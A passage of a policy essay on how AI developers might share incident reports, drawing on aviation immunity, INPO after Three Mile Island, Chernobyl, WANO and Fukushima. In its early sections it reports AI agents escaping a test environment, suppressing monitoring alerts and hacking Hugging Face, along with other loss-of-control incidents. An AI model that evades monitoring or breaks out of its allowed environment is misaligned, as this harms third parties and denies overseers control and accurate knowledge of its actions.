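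He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. Commenting on the federal guidance, National Law Review similarly suggests that companies investigate incidents under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. The guidance does not mention legal privilege, the rule that keeps a lawyer's confidential work out of court. Both pieces of advice are sensible for a single company, but its rivals will probably never read a report written to stay privileged.

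A safe harbour would remove some of this pressure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed that regulators protect developers from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. SAFE has no formal protection of this kind, according to Axios. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But support for a draft is weak evidence that companies will report their worst failures.

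California's suit against OpenAI is the first large test of the legal risk developers face when they are open about incidents. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued the company in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. He wants a court to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

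Part of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October report that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and listed the technical and independent reports it had published since the breach. Other developers may well conclude from the suit that they should publish less.

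But the suit also shows that voluntary disclosure can be incomplete. According to the complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by the time of the filing but had told investigators of more than 80. On those figures, at least 53 were unpublished. These were cases reported by the company, not 80 confirmed attacks, and some may have been trivial. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. A safe harbour broad enough to prevent such an inquiry could have left victims and other developers aware of only the 27 public incidents.

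Immunity may also do less to encourage candour in AI than in aviation. Justin Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft break the rules without a report, whereas the public knew nothing about several AI incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. Pilots who stay silent may still be caught, so immunity gives them a reason to report. Accascina conceded the point and said that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

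Suppose a failure would cost a developer $10 million if someone else exposed it and $4 million if the developer reported it first. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the developer thinks the chance of exposure is above 40%. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $1 million would lower that threshold to 10%. A penalty for concealment that doubled the cost of exposure would lower it to 20% without the safe harbour, and to 5% with it. These figures are invented, but they suggest that protection works best when combined with a duty to report. To put pressure on developers in a voluntary scheme, IAPS suggested that they pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

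A safe harbour would do most good for internal near misses, such as a failed escape attempt inside a laboratory, because they probably wouldn't come to light otherwise. A break-in at another company is fairly likely to be discovered, as it was at Hugging Face. Internal near misses also have no outside victims, so protecting reports of them usually wouldn't deprive anyone of evidence. ASRS similarly excludes accidents and crimes from its protections.

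The two aims conflict when an accident follows a near miss that was reported under legal protection. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Other developers would want to know about such near misses, but a prosecutor would also use them to show that a company had warning. If the law barred all use of them in court, a developer could report a danger, do nothing about it and be better placed to defend itself after the accident.

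A narrower safe harbour would protect only the report, so a prosecutor could not quote it in court but could still demand the logs and question the engineers. After air crashes, American law similarly bars plaintiffs from using the NTSB's conclusions about the cause as evidence but lets them use the facts its investigators collected. A narrower safe harbour would work only if the logs survive, so it would need GovAI's proposed rules on preserving data. SAFE's draft also asks members to keep prompts, records of agents' actions, permissions and credentials.

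Even then, a prosecutor who had read the report would know which logs to ask for, so lawyers might still advise companies not to report. Aviation dealt with this by sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA. In California, the attorney general who is suing OpenAI also enforces SB 53. NIST cannot prosecute anyone, so it is a better candidate for NASA's role if it keeps the identities of reporting companies from agencies that can prosecute.

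## Make competitors act on each other's lessons: US nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979, American nuclear operators had no reliable way to make one another act on a reported failure. That year, the accident at Three Mile Island repeated a sequence of events that another plant had survived 18 months earlier.

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water past the hot core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser regulates the pressure, and a relief valve on it opens when the pressure gets too high. If the valve sticks open, the reactor loses water and pressure. The remaining water starts to boil, and steam in the pipes pushes water up into the pressuriser. The gauge there shows a rising level while the reactor is draining, so an operator who trusts it will think the reactor has too much water.

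This happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The valve stuck, the gauge reading rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes the operators closed a second valve, which stopped the leak. There were no serious consequences.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and leaked for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. They cut the emergency water flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the core uncovered for long periods. The accident cost at least $1 billion, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*.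 The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

### Who knew, and where the warning stopped

Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had built both reactors. Before the accident, B&W staff, an engineer at another utility, and staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, had all recognised the danger.

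| When | Who had reason to act | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | B&W and the NRC investigated the Davis-Besse incident | Neither told other utilities what operators should do |
| January 1978 | An NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake | The NRC did not notify utilities |
| February 1978 | A senior B&W engineer asked for clearer instructions to operators | The warning stayed inside B&W |
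| About March 1978 | The relief valve at Three Mile Island itself stuck open | The utility installed the light that later misled its operators |
| April 1978 | An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority sent B&W an analysis of the problem | B&W took nine months to reply and never told its customers |

The Kemeny Commission believed that the B&W engineer's warning could have prevented the accident, but wrote that it "fell between the cracks". Relief valves had stuck open at B&W plants nine times before Three Mile Island. B&W had the reports and was best placed to see the pattern, but it had not told its customers about those failures either.

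Even if B&W had sent a warning letter in February 1978, it could easily still have been awaiting review at the time of the accident 13 months later. Metropolitan Edison, which ran Three Mile Island, gave reports from other plants to analysts who had no nuclear background and no instructions on how to screen them. Passing a summary to the right person sometimes took several months. The employee who reviewed the summaries for the training department often took several more to get to them, and the department held only one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

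### How the operators' institute follows a lesson through

The utilities founded INPO, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in the same year. Every organisation legally responsible for building or running a commercial American reactor has always been a member, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In 2007 it had 27 members, a budget of $81.6 million and about 360 staff, some of them on loan from the utilities.

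American plants sent INPO more than 2,000 event reports a year, or 30 to 40 per site, usually within 50 days of the event. INPO staff screened them for significance and for whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, then wrote up the important ones for the whole industry. When one plant found cylinder scoring that could have disabled an emergency diesel generator, other plants were able to inspect their own generators before anything failed.

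Members have to evaluate the recommendations in INPO's most serious class of report and take appropriate action. INPO inspectors then check at each plant whether the action worked. During one such check, a team found a transformer problem that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure.

Fifty days is slow compared with the AI proposals. In the earlier example of fifteen developers that each run into the same flaw about once every two years, we would expect about 0.9 repeats during a 50-day delay, even if everyone installed the fix the day the report arrived. Under SAFE's draft, a first report would be due within four business days, but SAFE would rely on companies' own accounts of their fixes, whereas INPO sends people to check.

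Some of those people come from other utilities. A team of 15 to 20 visits each plant about every two years, watches the staff at work and tests control-room crews in a simulator. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, describes a two-week visit by 20 evaluators to the Nine Mile Point plant in New York. Their preliminary findings listed five strengths and two areas for improvement. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind. They take what they see back to their own plants, so the inspections also spread good practice that nobody would write up as an incident report.

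INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin to nuclear safety substantially reduced). It gives the grade privately to the plant's chief executive and does not publish it. But chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants have to explain their problems and plans to the others, Claims Journal reported in 2010. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about its coal plants.

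Poor training had been one of the main failures at Three Mile Island, and INPO also supervises the accreditation of training programmes. An independent board decides whether each plant's programmes meet the standard, and at most two of its five sitting members may come from utilities. In 2006 the board renewed 148 of 160 programmes and put the other 12, at two plants, on six months' probation. Both plants improved their programmes and passed. The NRC accepts this accreditation as meeting its own training requirements, so a plant that lost it would have to answer to the government as well as to its peers.

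Insurance adds a financial penalty. Utilities that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, have told INPO to share their evaluation reports with the insurer, which checks them for anything that could affect insurability. Insurers also use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what premium to charge, according to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

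If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board of directors. The last step is suspension from membership. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would make it harder for a utility to get insurance. Leaving would therefore be expensive, although membership is legally voluntary.

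INPO's confidentiality rules offer one way to deal with the risk that prosecutors might use reports. Members keep evaluation reports private and avoid bringing them into lawsuits. But if INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require the utility to report, it must make sure the NRC hears of it. Plants may also show their evaluations to the NRC on site, and INPO encourages this. The rules therefore protect frank assessments of how a plant is run without protecting a company that hides what it must legally disclose.

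### Hostages of each other

The best-known explanation of why rival companies accepted all this is that an accident at any one of them would seriously harm the others. Rees's history of the industry's reform, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over a hundred interviews. He describes safety practices before 1979 as appalling and INPO as a powerful force in changing them. He calls the new arrangement "communitarian" regulation, in which the industry sets shared standards and holds its members to them.

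The public did treat the industry as a single body. Nuclear development in the United States came to a halt after Three Mile Island, and Germany phased out nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Operators concluded that they would, in Morris's words, "sink or swim together."

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an accident at any one of fifteen firms would cost each of the others $200 million because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. One firm has a lesson that would cut the yearly chance of an accident at each of the other fourteen by 0.1 percentage points. Sharing it is worth 14 × 0.001 × $200 million, or $2.8 million a year, to that firm. If instead a failed firm's customers simply went to its rivals, and each rival gained $50 million on balance, sharing the same lesson would cost the firm $0.7 million a year in expected business. A firm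 therefore gains financially from sharing only if the damage that spreads to it from a rival's accident is larger than the business it picks up.

Shared danger gives a firm a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but much less reason to spend more on its own plant, since most of the benefit goes to the other firms. INPO therefore needed grades and inspections as well as a common interest. American utilities shared this danger before 1979 too, but acted on it only after Three Mile Island.

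### Peach Bottom

At Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, peers saw early that the operator was failing but had great difficulty getting it to change. In December 1984 INPO evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" and longstanding problems, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. A year later they listed 431 shortfalls, about a third of them in staff performance. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low" and that nothing would improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

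The NRC's view was less consistent. In June 1986 its annual report described Peach Bottom's staff as well qualified, with a positive attitude to nuclear safety. The next month the NRC told a congressional committee that the plant was one of the ten most hazardous in the country.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, 27 months after INPO first found that it was in decline. Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and having rubber-band fights. The company moved slowly even after the order. When INPO returned in October, it found little evidence that the company had held its senior managers to account, and 22 of the 23 drawings it checked in one control room were out of date.

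Pate attacked the company's reorganisation plan in January 1988 because most of the managers who had been ineffective for years still held the key posts. He called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president resigned in February, and its chairman retired in April. The NRC allowed the plant to restart a year later, after a shutdown that a company spokesman said had cost $300 million.

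INPO's criticism clearly mattered, since Three Mile Island Alert attributes both departures to it. But its private letter in 1986 had not produced enough change. When its 1988 criticism became public, the company was already paying about $5 million a month for replacement electricity because of the NRC's order. The NRC was also pressing for changes in corporate management, and in October 1987 had put off reviewing the company's reorganisation plan because it did not deal with weaknesses there. The company's peers had diagnosed the problem early and accurately, but it was pressure from the regulator that made their diagnosis too expensive to ignore.

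Confidentiality caused trouble here too. In September 1988 Pennsylvania's governor ordered INPO and the company to release their files on the plant, which he wanted to see before it restarted. The company appealed, and the state got access to confidential material only in February 1989, under an agreement.

### How much of the improvement belongs to INPO

In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power and had six automatic scrams (sudden emergency shutdowns) a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no automatic scrams in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. These are INPO's figures, and nobody disputes that the plants run far better than they did.

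The fall in scrams is too large for ordinary learning from experience to explain. If all plants had the same risk, a year in which most of them had no scram would imply a rate below 0.7 per plant, a cut of nearly 90% from six. American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by the 1979 accident and roughly 3,000 by 2007. At a learning exponent of 0.3, that extra experience would cut the rate by only about 45%. Something else caused much of the fall, and INPO is one of several candidates.

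The NRC was changing at the same time. It graded every plant every 12 to 24 months. In the late 1980s, after a serious loss of cooling-water supply at Davis-Besse in 1985, it also began a "Watch List" of plants that needed closer attention, according to the NRC. INPO was judging the same plants in the same years, so a manager who replaced a faulty pump may have been responding to either organization or both.

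Owners also had money at stake. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. At that price, six a year would cost a plant $60 million, and preventing about eight across the country would save enough to cover INPO's entire 2007 budget. Utilities had good reason to want fewer shutdowns even without INPO, though INPO may have shown them how to achieve that.

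Age also matters, because many reactors were new in the early 1980s and crews find and fix a new plant's faults over its first years. Owners later replaced troublesome equipment, including the steam generators whose leaks had caused many of that period's lost operating days. Some weak plants closed, which raises the median even if no surviving plant improves.

Every American operator joined INPO, so its members cannot be compared with American non-members. Camacho reports that MIT researchers modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This supports INPO's claims, but any such model has to estimate how American plants would have performed without INPO from plants that all belonged to it.

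INPO's response to particular problems is more direct evidence. Main generator failures that cut or delayed power production doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the scrams they caused across the industry rose from about two a year to about five. After the industry identified the trend, INPO began sending specialists to plants in 2004 to examine their generators. By 2007 the trend had stabilised and, in INPO's words, "may be beginning to improve". That is a modest result after three years, and INPO was judging its own work. More than twenty years of sharing had also not prevented a new run of failures in ageing equipment.

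The absence of another severe accident is weaker evidence than it looks. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog POGO, reports that an NRC commissioner said in 1985 that the commission had put the chance of another one within twenty years at about 50-50. If that estimate was right and nothing had improved since, the chance of reaching 2026 without a severe accident would still have been about one in four.

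Running reliably doesn't guarantee safety either. An early statistical analysis of American plants found no relation between how much they ran and how they scored on five of the regulator's safety indicators. Recent ratings are little help in testing this, because almost every plant does well on them. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its best category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. INPO now counts "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of more serious ones, and aims to halve them between 2020 and 2030. Place said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that the industry had beaten the target every year so far. These counts would be a better measure of safety than running time, but INPO doesn't publish them.

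INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit for fewer shutdowns, though no available evidence shows how much. The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO got results partly because the NRC backed it. If so, the credit can't be divided between the two.

### Davis-Besse again, in 2002

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water.

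The hazard was already known. In 1988 the NRC had asked operators of this type of reactor to show that they had programmes against boric acid corrosion, after leaks had damaged other plants. In 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which has the same make of reactor, found dangerous cracks in the same kind of nozzle. The NRC then asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year, but the owner of Davis-Besse persuaded the agency to wait until February.

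By 2002 the warning had reached the people who needed it, as it had not in 1977, and INPO, the NRC's inspectors, the insurer and the chief executives' meetings were all in place. Acid had been corroding the lid for several years, so at least one INPO team must have visited during that time. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had given no plant its lowest grade for more than ten years, so Davis-Besse cannot have had that grade in the years before the discovery, even though it had almost no safety margin left.

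INPO blamed a weak safety culture at the plant. In its report, it told all operators to review the case with their managers and supervisors, assess their own attitudes to safety regularly, and investigate any abnormal condition they could not readily explain. Every American plant carried out the recommendations, and evaluation teams checked that they had. In 2003 INPO also began separate inspections for leaks and corrosion in reactors of this type. The response was thorough, but it came after an event that luck had kept from becoming an accident.

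Visiting experts can also miss what employees are afraid to tell them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), safety problems built up at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in the 1990s because workers feared retaliation from managers for reporting them. The NRC was receiving about 50 allegations a year from the plant. It eventually fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record, and the cost of making repairs while the plant's reactors were shut down nearly bankrupted the company. INPO had been evaluating plants for more than a decade by the time of the fine.

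The regulator may also relax because the industry inspects itself. POGO quotes an NRC official in 1987 complaining that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive" than the NRC's own, and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer government inspections. INPO also wrote part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the country's latest safety report to other governments, published in May 2026. Some cooperation is sensible, but if INPO's influence depends on the threat of government action, cutting inspections could weaken both the threat and INPO's influence.

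### Which conditions AI developers share

AI developers only partly share the first condition, a public that blames the whole industry. After the break-ins of 2026, the White House demanded incident reports from every developer, including those without an incident, but California sued only OpenAI. Penalties aimed at one company are fairer, but they make its rivals less likely to see its failures as their problem. No AI accident has yet affected the industry as much as Three Mile Island affected nuclear power.

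A more serious difference is that AI developers compete directly. For most of INPO's early years, American utilities had their own territories and did not compete for customers. When some later did, the industry reaffirmed its commitment to sharing, so competition does not make peer review impossible. But utilities all sell the same electricity, and explaining how one maintains a pump reveals little that would help a competitor. AI developers compete on how well their models perform, and visiting experts from a rival would see some of what makes those models perform well.

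Nuclear plants also have more in common than AI models do. Diesel generators and transformers are similar from plant to plant, and so are their faults. INPO's experience suggests that lessons about how people work may transfer more easily between different designs. Its staff have helped bring a gas-cooled reactor in China into operation by advising on operations, maintenance and organisation, although the design is quite unlike American ones. Peer reviewers at an AI laboratory could similarly look at who watches agents during a test, who has the authority to stop it, and whether staff notice a simulated escape, without needing to know how the company trained the model.

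A visit every two years would be too infrequent for AI developers, since a developer may release several models in between. INPO now also monitors plants continuously, using data that every plant reports in the same form. To do the same, AI developers would first have to agree on what to count.

AI developers have no counterpart to the nuclear operators' mutual insurer. Such an insurer would make each member pay for the others' accidents, giving them a reason to demand one another's inspection reports and charge careless members more. But premiums might be hard to set, because there have been too few accidents to estimate the risk.

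The cost of a peer body need not be a great obstacle. INPO's 2007 budget was about $3 million per member, a small sum for a leading AI company. Finding the staff is harder. INPO had about 13 staff per member, plus hundreds of visiting experts. At the same ratio, a body for fifteen AI developers would need about 200 people who understand the technology well enough to question those who build it.

No American agency licenses AI models, so none can close a developer's operations as the NRC closed Peach Bottom. The European Commission has a power closer to the NRC's, since it can restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market, but developers do not need its permission before release. The outside groups that OpenAI has hired to assess its models can report a weakness to the company. They cannot raise it with the chief executives of its rivals, and they have no regulator behind them to penalize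 a company that ignores it. Simpson and colleagues addressed five of their recommendations to industry bodies and two to national regulators, and the nuclear record supports involving both. Until a government has a power like the NRC's, pressure might have to come from large customers or insurers that refuse to deal with a developer whose peers have not inspected it.

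## Bring in every operator as the number grows

INPO's members all worked in one country, under one regulator. Soviet nuclear plants also answered to one government, and several ran the same type of reactor, the RBMK, which should have made it easy to share lessons. Yet before an RBMK exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, other RBMKs had shown the faults that probably destroyed it.

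### What other plants knew before Chernobyl

Under some conditions, steam bubbles in an RBMK reactor's cooling water sped up the nuclear reaction, and the faster reaction made more steam. The emergency shutdown system could make this worse, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. Each RBMK rod had a graphite section below its absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, about 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite at the bottom of the core. As the rod went back in, the graphite pushed that water out and sped up the reaction there before the absorbing part arrived. If enough rods started from the top, pressing the emergency button could increase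 the power for several seconds.

An early warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at the Leningrad plant's first reactor destroyed a fuel channel, one of the tubes that hold the fuel, and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. A ministry commission set up afterwards understood that the reactor's design was at fault, and experts called for a faster emergency shutdown system. But nobody told the people in charge of the other RBMK plants the real cause.

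One lesson from Leningrad did reach Chernobyl, but only as a rule, without the reason for it. After 1975, according to Nuclear Engineering International, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run a reactor with the equivalent of fewer than 26 control rods in the core, and had to shut it down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl thought the limit was there to keep power evenly spread, and did not know that it also kept the emergency shutdown working. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it. The operators broke the limit for several hours on the day before the accident and again on the night it happened.

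In late 1983, start-up tests revealed the fault in the rods at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. This time the chief designer did warn every RBMK plant, saying that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never imposed the limit or corrected the rods, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Those conditions arose nearly two and a half years later, during an electrical test for which the operators had withdrawn most of the rods. The IAEA's advisers could not say for certain what started the runaway, but thought that inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor.

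Soviet officials announced the main safety improvements within a month and a half of the explosion. Engineers had proposed several of them years earlier, so officials did not need new research to identify them.

Foreign operators at first received a misleading account. In August 1986 Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the plant's staff had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking rules, and did not mention the fault in the control rods. Western analysts seem to have been the first to suggest it publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. The IAEA's advisers shifted much of the blame from the operators to the design only in 1992. The IAEA also concluded that the Soviet Union had not acted on Three Mile Island's lessons about training operators and studying past failures, although the Kemeny Commission had published its findings on that accident in 1979.

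### A worldwide association without legal powers

Nuclear operators founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989, during the Cold War. It had centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo and a coordinating office in London, and it modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Each centre answers to its own regional governing board for the quality of its work. This probably made it easier for Soviet and American operators to join the same body, since neither had to accept the other as its inspector.

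WANO members report events to one another and receive peer reviews, the results of which WANO keeps largely private. It understands transparency as sharing within the membership (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018) and treats communication with the public as a separate matter. WANO has no legal power to make a plant change anything or to close one.

WANO has more than 125 members with over 460 reactors, and it says that every operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs. Members are not tied to a regional centre by location. INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier that the Atlanta centre works with plants in Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China as well as North America. Several utilities moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris one because of the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the Chornobyl NPP has made the same move. They could leave a centre they no longer wanted to work with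 without leaving WANO.

But members do not always take part. In 2011 WANO reported that about 30 reactors, of roughly 450 in operation, sent it no event reports. Its goal was only one report per reactor per year. American plants were sending INPO 30 to 40 per site, though the two bodies may have counted different kinds of event. WANO had reviewed every nuclear station in the world at least once, but 21 had waited longer than its six-year target for their latest review, some of them 10 to 13 years.

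WANO also found that 62% of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to failures that the industry had already recorded. These events happened even though every operator was a WANO member. If operators had prevented all of them by applying the recorded lessons perfectly, 38% of the most important events would have remained. That is still slightly more than the one third to which each AI developer's accident rate must fall if the number of developers triples. Even the 38% is optimistic, because an earlier lesson may not be enough to prevent a similar event.

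### What Fukushima tested

On 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the flood defences of the Blayais nuclear plant in south-western France. The water disabled some of the emergency cooling pumps for two of the plant's reactors. The operators kept the plant safe, but the incident showed that one flood could knock out several safety systems at once, however many backups a plant had. EDF, the French utility, raised the defences at Blayais and reviewed the flood risk at its other plants.

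On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and switchboards at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry found in 2012 that both TEPCO, which owned the plant, and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its power, but had not made the plant safe against one.

EDF was reacting to a flood at its own plant, so the French response does not show that operators learn from one another. A Japanese engineer could also reasonably have doubted that defences against a storm on an estuary were a guide to what Fukushima needed against a tsunami. But both plants had vital equipment where a single flood could reach it. By 2006 the people responsible for Fukushima knew about this weakness, and no other operator could make them fix it.

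WANO set up a commission within three weeks of the disaster to work out what it should change (WANO, 2015). *Moves to strengthen WANO* (World Nuclear News) reports that some 600 participants unanimously approved the commission's proposals that October. Twelve projects followed, due for completion by 2015, on subjects including emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel stored on site, earlier notice of events and help for a plant in trouble. WANO also moved from one peer review every six years to one every four, with a follow-up visit in between, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

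The hardest project was reviewing whether plants' designs were robust enough. WANO's members run plants, so reactor designers and fuel suppliers do not belong, apart from Areva, the French company that also operated a reprocessing plant. The makers of the reactors at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had each known of a dangerous weakness before the accident, so an association without designers leaves out some of the people with the most important warnings.

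More recently, WANO has moved towards regular contact with members rather than relying mainly on a full review every few years, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. WANO says its twelve projects succeeded, but finishing a project does not prove that plants are safer. Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026), in *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*, note that limited disclosure of peer-review results makes it hard to link WANO's work to outcomes. They compared Japan, China and South Korea, whose operators all take part in WANO's reviews, and found that each country applies the lessons differently. Differences in reactor types, regulators' independence and attitudes to foreign standards all hindered standardization.

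### New reactor companies and INPO

INPO now faces companies that have never run a reactor, whereas WANO had to bring in operators that already did. Dozens of organisations are exploring new reactors in the United States, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, and in April 2026 Camacho reported that several were reluctant to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a Department of Energy (DOE) programme that aimed to have new reactors running by 4 July, only Natura Resources was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join during the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join INPO programmes but did not commit, and the other four gave no answer.

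Their reasons were partly financial. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, said that newcomers question any expense that does not add directly to profits. They have not seen INPO make a plant more reliable, so they are more likely to regard it as red tape. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit to a system built around large reactors because the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee very small ones. Until then, Aalo would follow good practice from INPO and other sources without joining INPO. Companies also want to protect their designs from competitors, which Place called understandable.

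INPO has tried to make joining easier. It invites newcomers to an advisory committee where they can say what they need, and it is adapting its training accreditation to new types of reactor. By April it had 11 reactor vendors in its supplier programme, had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven other companies and was in early talks with five more. Place said these were most of the leading companies in the field. INPO had not spoken to a few, including some in the DOE programme.

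Place's main argument to newcomers was the shared danger that had united utilities after Three Mile Island. That argument is weaker for a startup with no reactors. A rival's accident would threaten an established utility's existing plants, whereas a startup risks mainly its investors' money and its future plans. The utilities therefore have more reason to want startups in INPO than startups have to join.

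Government rules still push some newcomers towards INPO. A company that applies for one of the two established types of NRC licence must meet the commission's training rule, usually through INPO's accreditation. The DOE programme authorises reactors separately, and in January Place said that INPO had not decided its role there. Companies in that programme can therefore build and start their first reactors with less contact with INPO than they would need for a commercial plant.

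The NRC's chair cited safety culture to justify fewer inspections, but that culture belongs to companies that INPO has inspected for decades. Most of the new reactors are small, which should limit the harm from an accident, but the companies with the least experience were also the least involved in the industry's system for learning from failures.

### Which AI developers share, and which do not

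The Frontier Model Forum, the main private channel between AI developers, had six members in June 2026. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a US House committee, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had signed the Forum's voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

That list leaves out xAI and Nvidia in the United States, Mistral in France, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. By this count, six of fifteen developers of powerful models belong to the Forum, though another list of fifteen could fairly include a few different names. Most of the nine outside the Forum release at least some models with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

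Some of the nine may share through other channels. Nvidia backs SAFE, but in August OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the alliance behind it. If SAFE starts with the same members, lessons Nvidia reports there might not reach OpenAI, and Nvidia might not see what OpenAI shares with the Forum.

If all fifteen developers have the same flaw but only six belong to the pool, the nine outsiders learn nothing from the members, and each eventually runs into the flaw. As in the earlier example, each developer runs into it about once every two years on average, and a fix takes four months to spread between members. One of the six members runs into it first, and each of the other five has a 15% chance of a repeat before the fix arrives. That makes 9 + 1 + 0.8, or about 10.8 failures. All but the industry's first are repeats, which leaves 9.8, compared with 14 if nobody shared and 2.1 if all fifteen did.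 A pool with 40% of developers therefore prevents only 30% of the repeats, while full membership would prevent 85%.

The table also shows the total number of accidents compared with five developers that do not share incidents. It uses the earlier learning formula with a learning exponent of 0.3 and a spillover share of one third. It assumes that all developers are the same size and that newcomers add to the total amount of work.

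| Who shares, among fifteen developers | Expected repeats of one common flaw | Accidents, as a multiple of the five-developer total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14.0 | 3.00 |
| Six members, in private | 9.8 | 2.69 |
| Six members, who also publish | 3.2 | 2.19 |
| All fifteen | 2.1 | 1.78 |

Sharing among six members barely reduces the industry's accidents, and better sharing within the group would help only a little more. Even if each member learned as much from the others' experience as from its own, total accidents would still be 2.5 times the original number, because the nine outsiders would have as many accidents as before.

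The assumption of equal size probably exaggerates the problem. If the six members run most of the world's AI agents, they also have most of the opportunities for failure, so their agreement covers a larger share of the risk than their share of companies. Open-weight models weaken this argument, because a developer that releases one doesn't run all the copies. The Forum's membership would then be incomplete, as WANO's is, but it would lack many of the operators rather than the designers.

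### Whether publishing is enough

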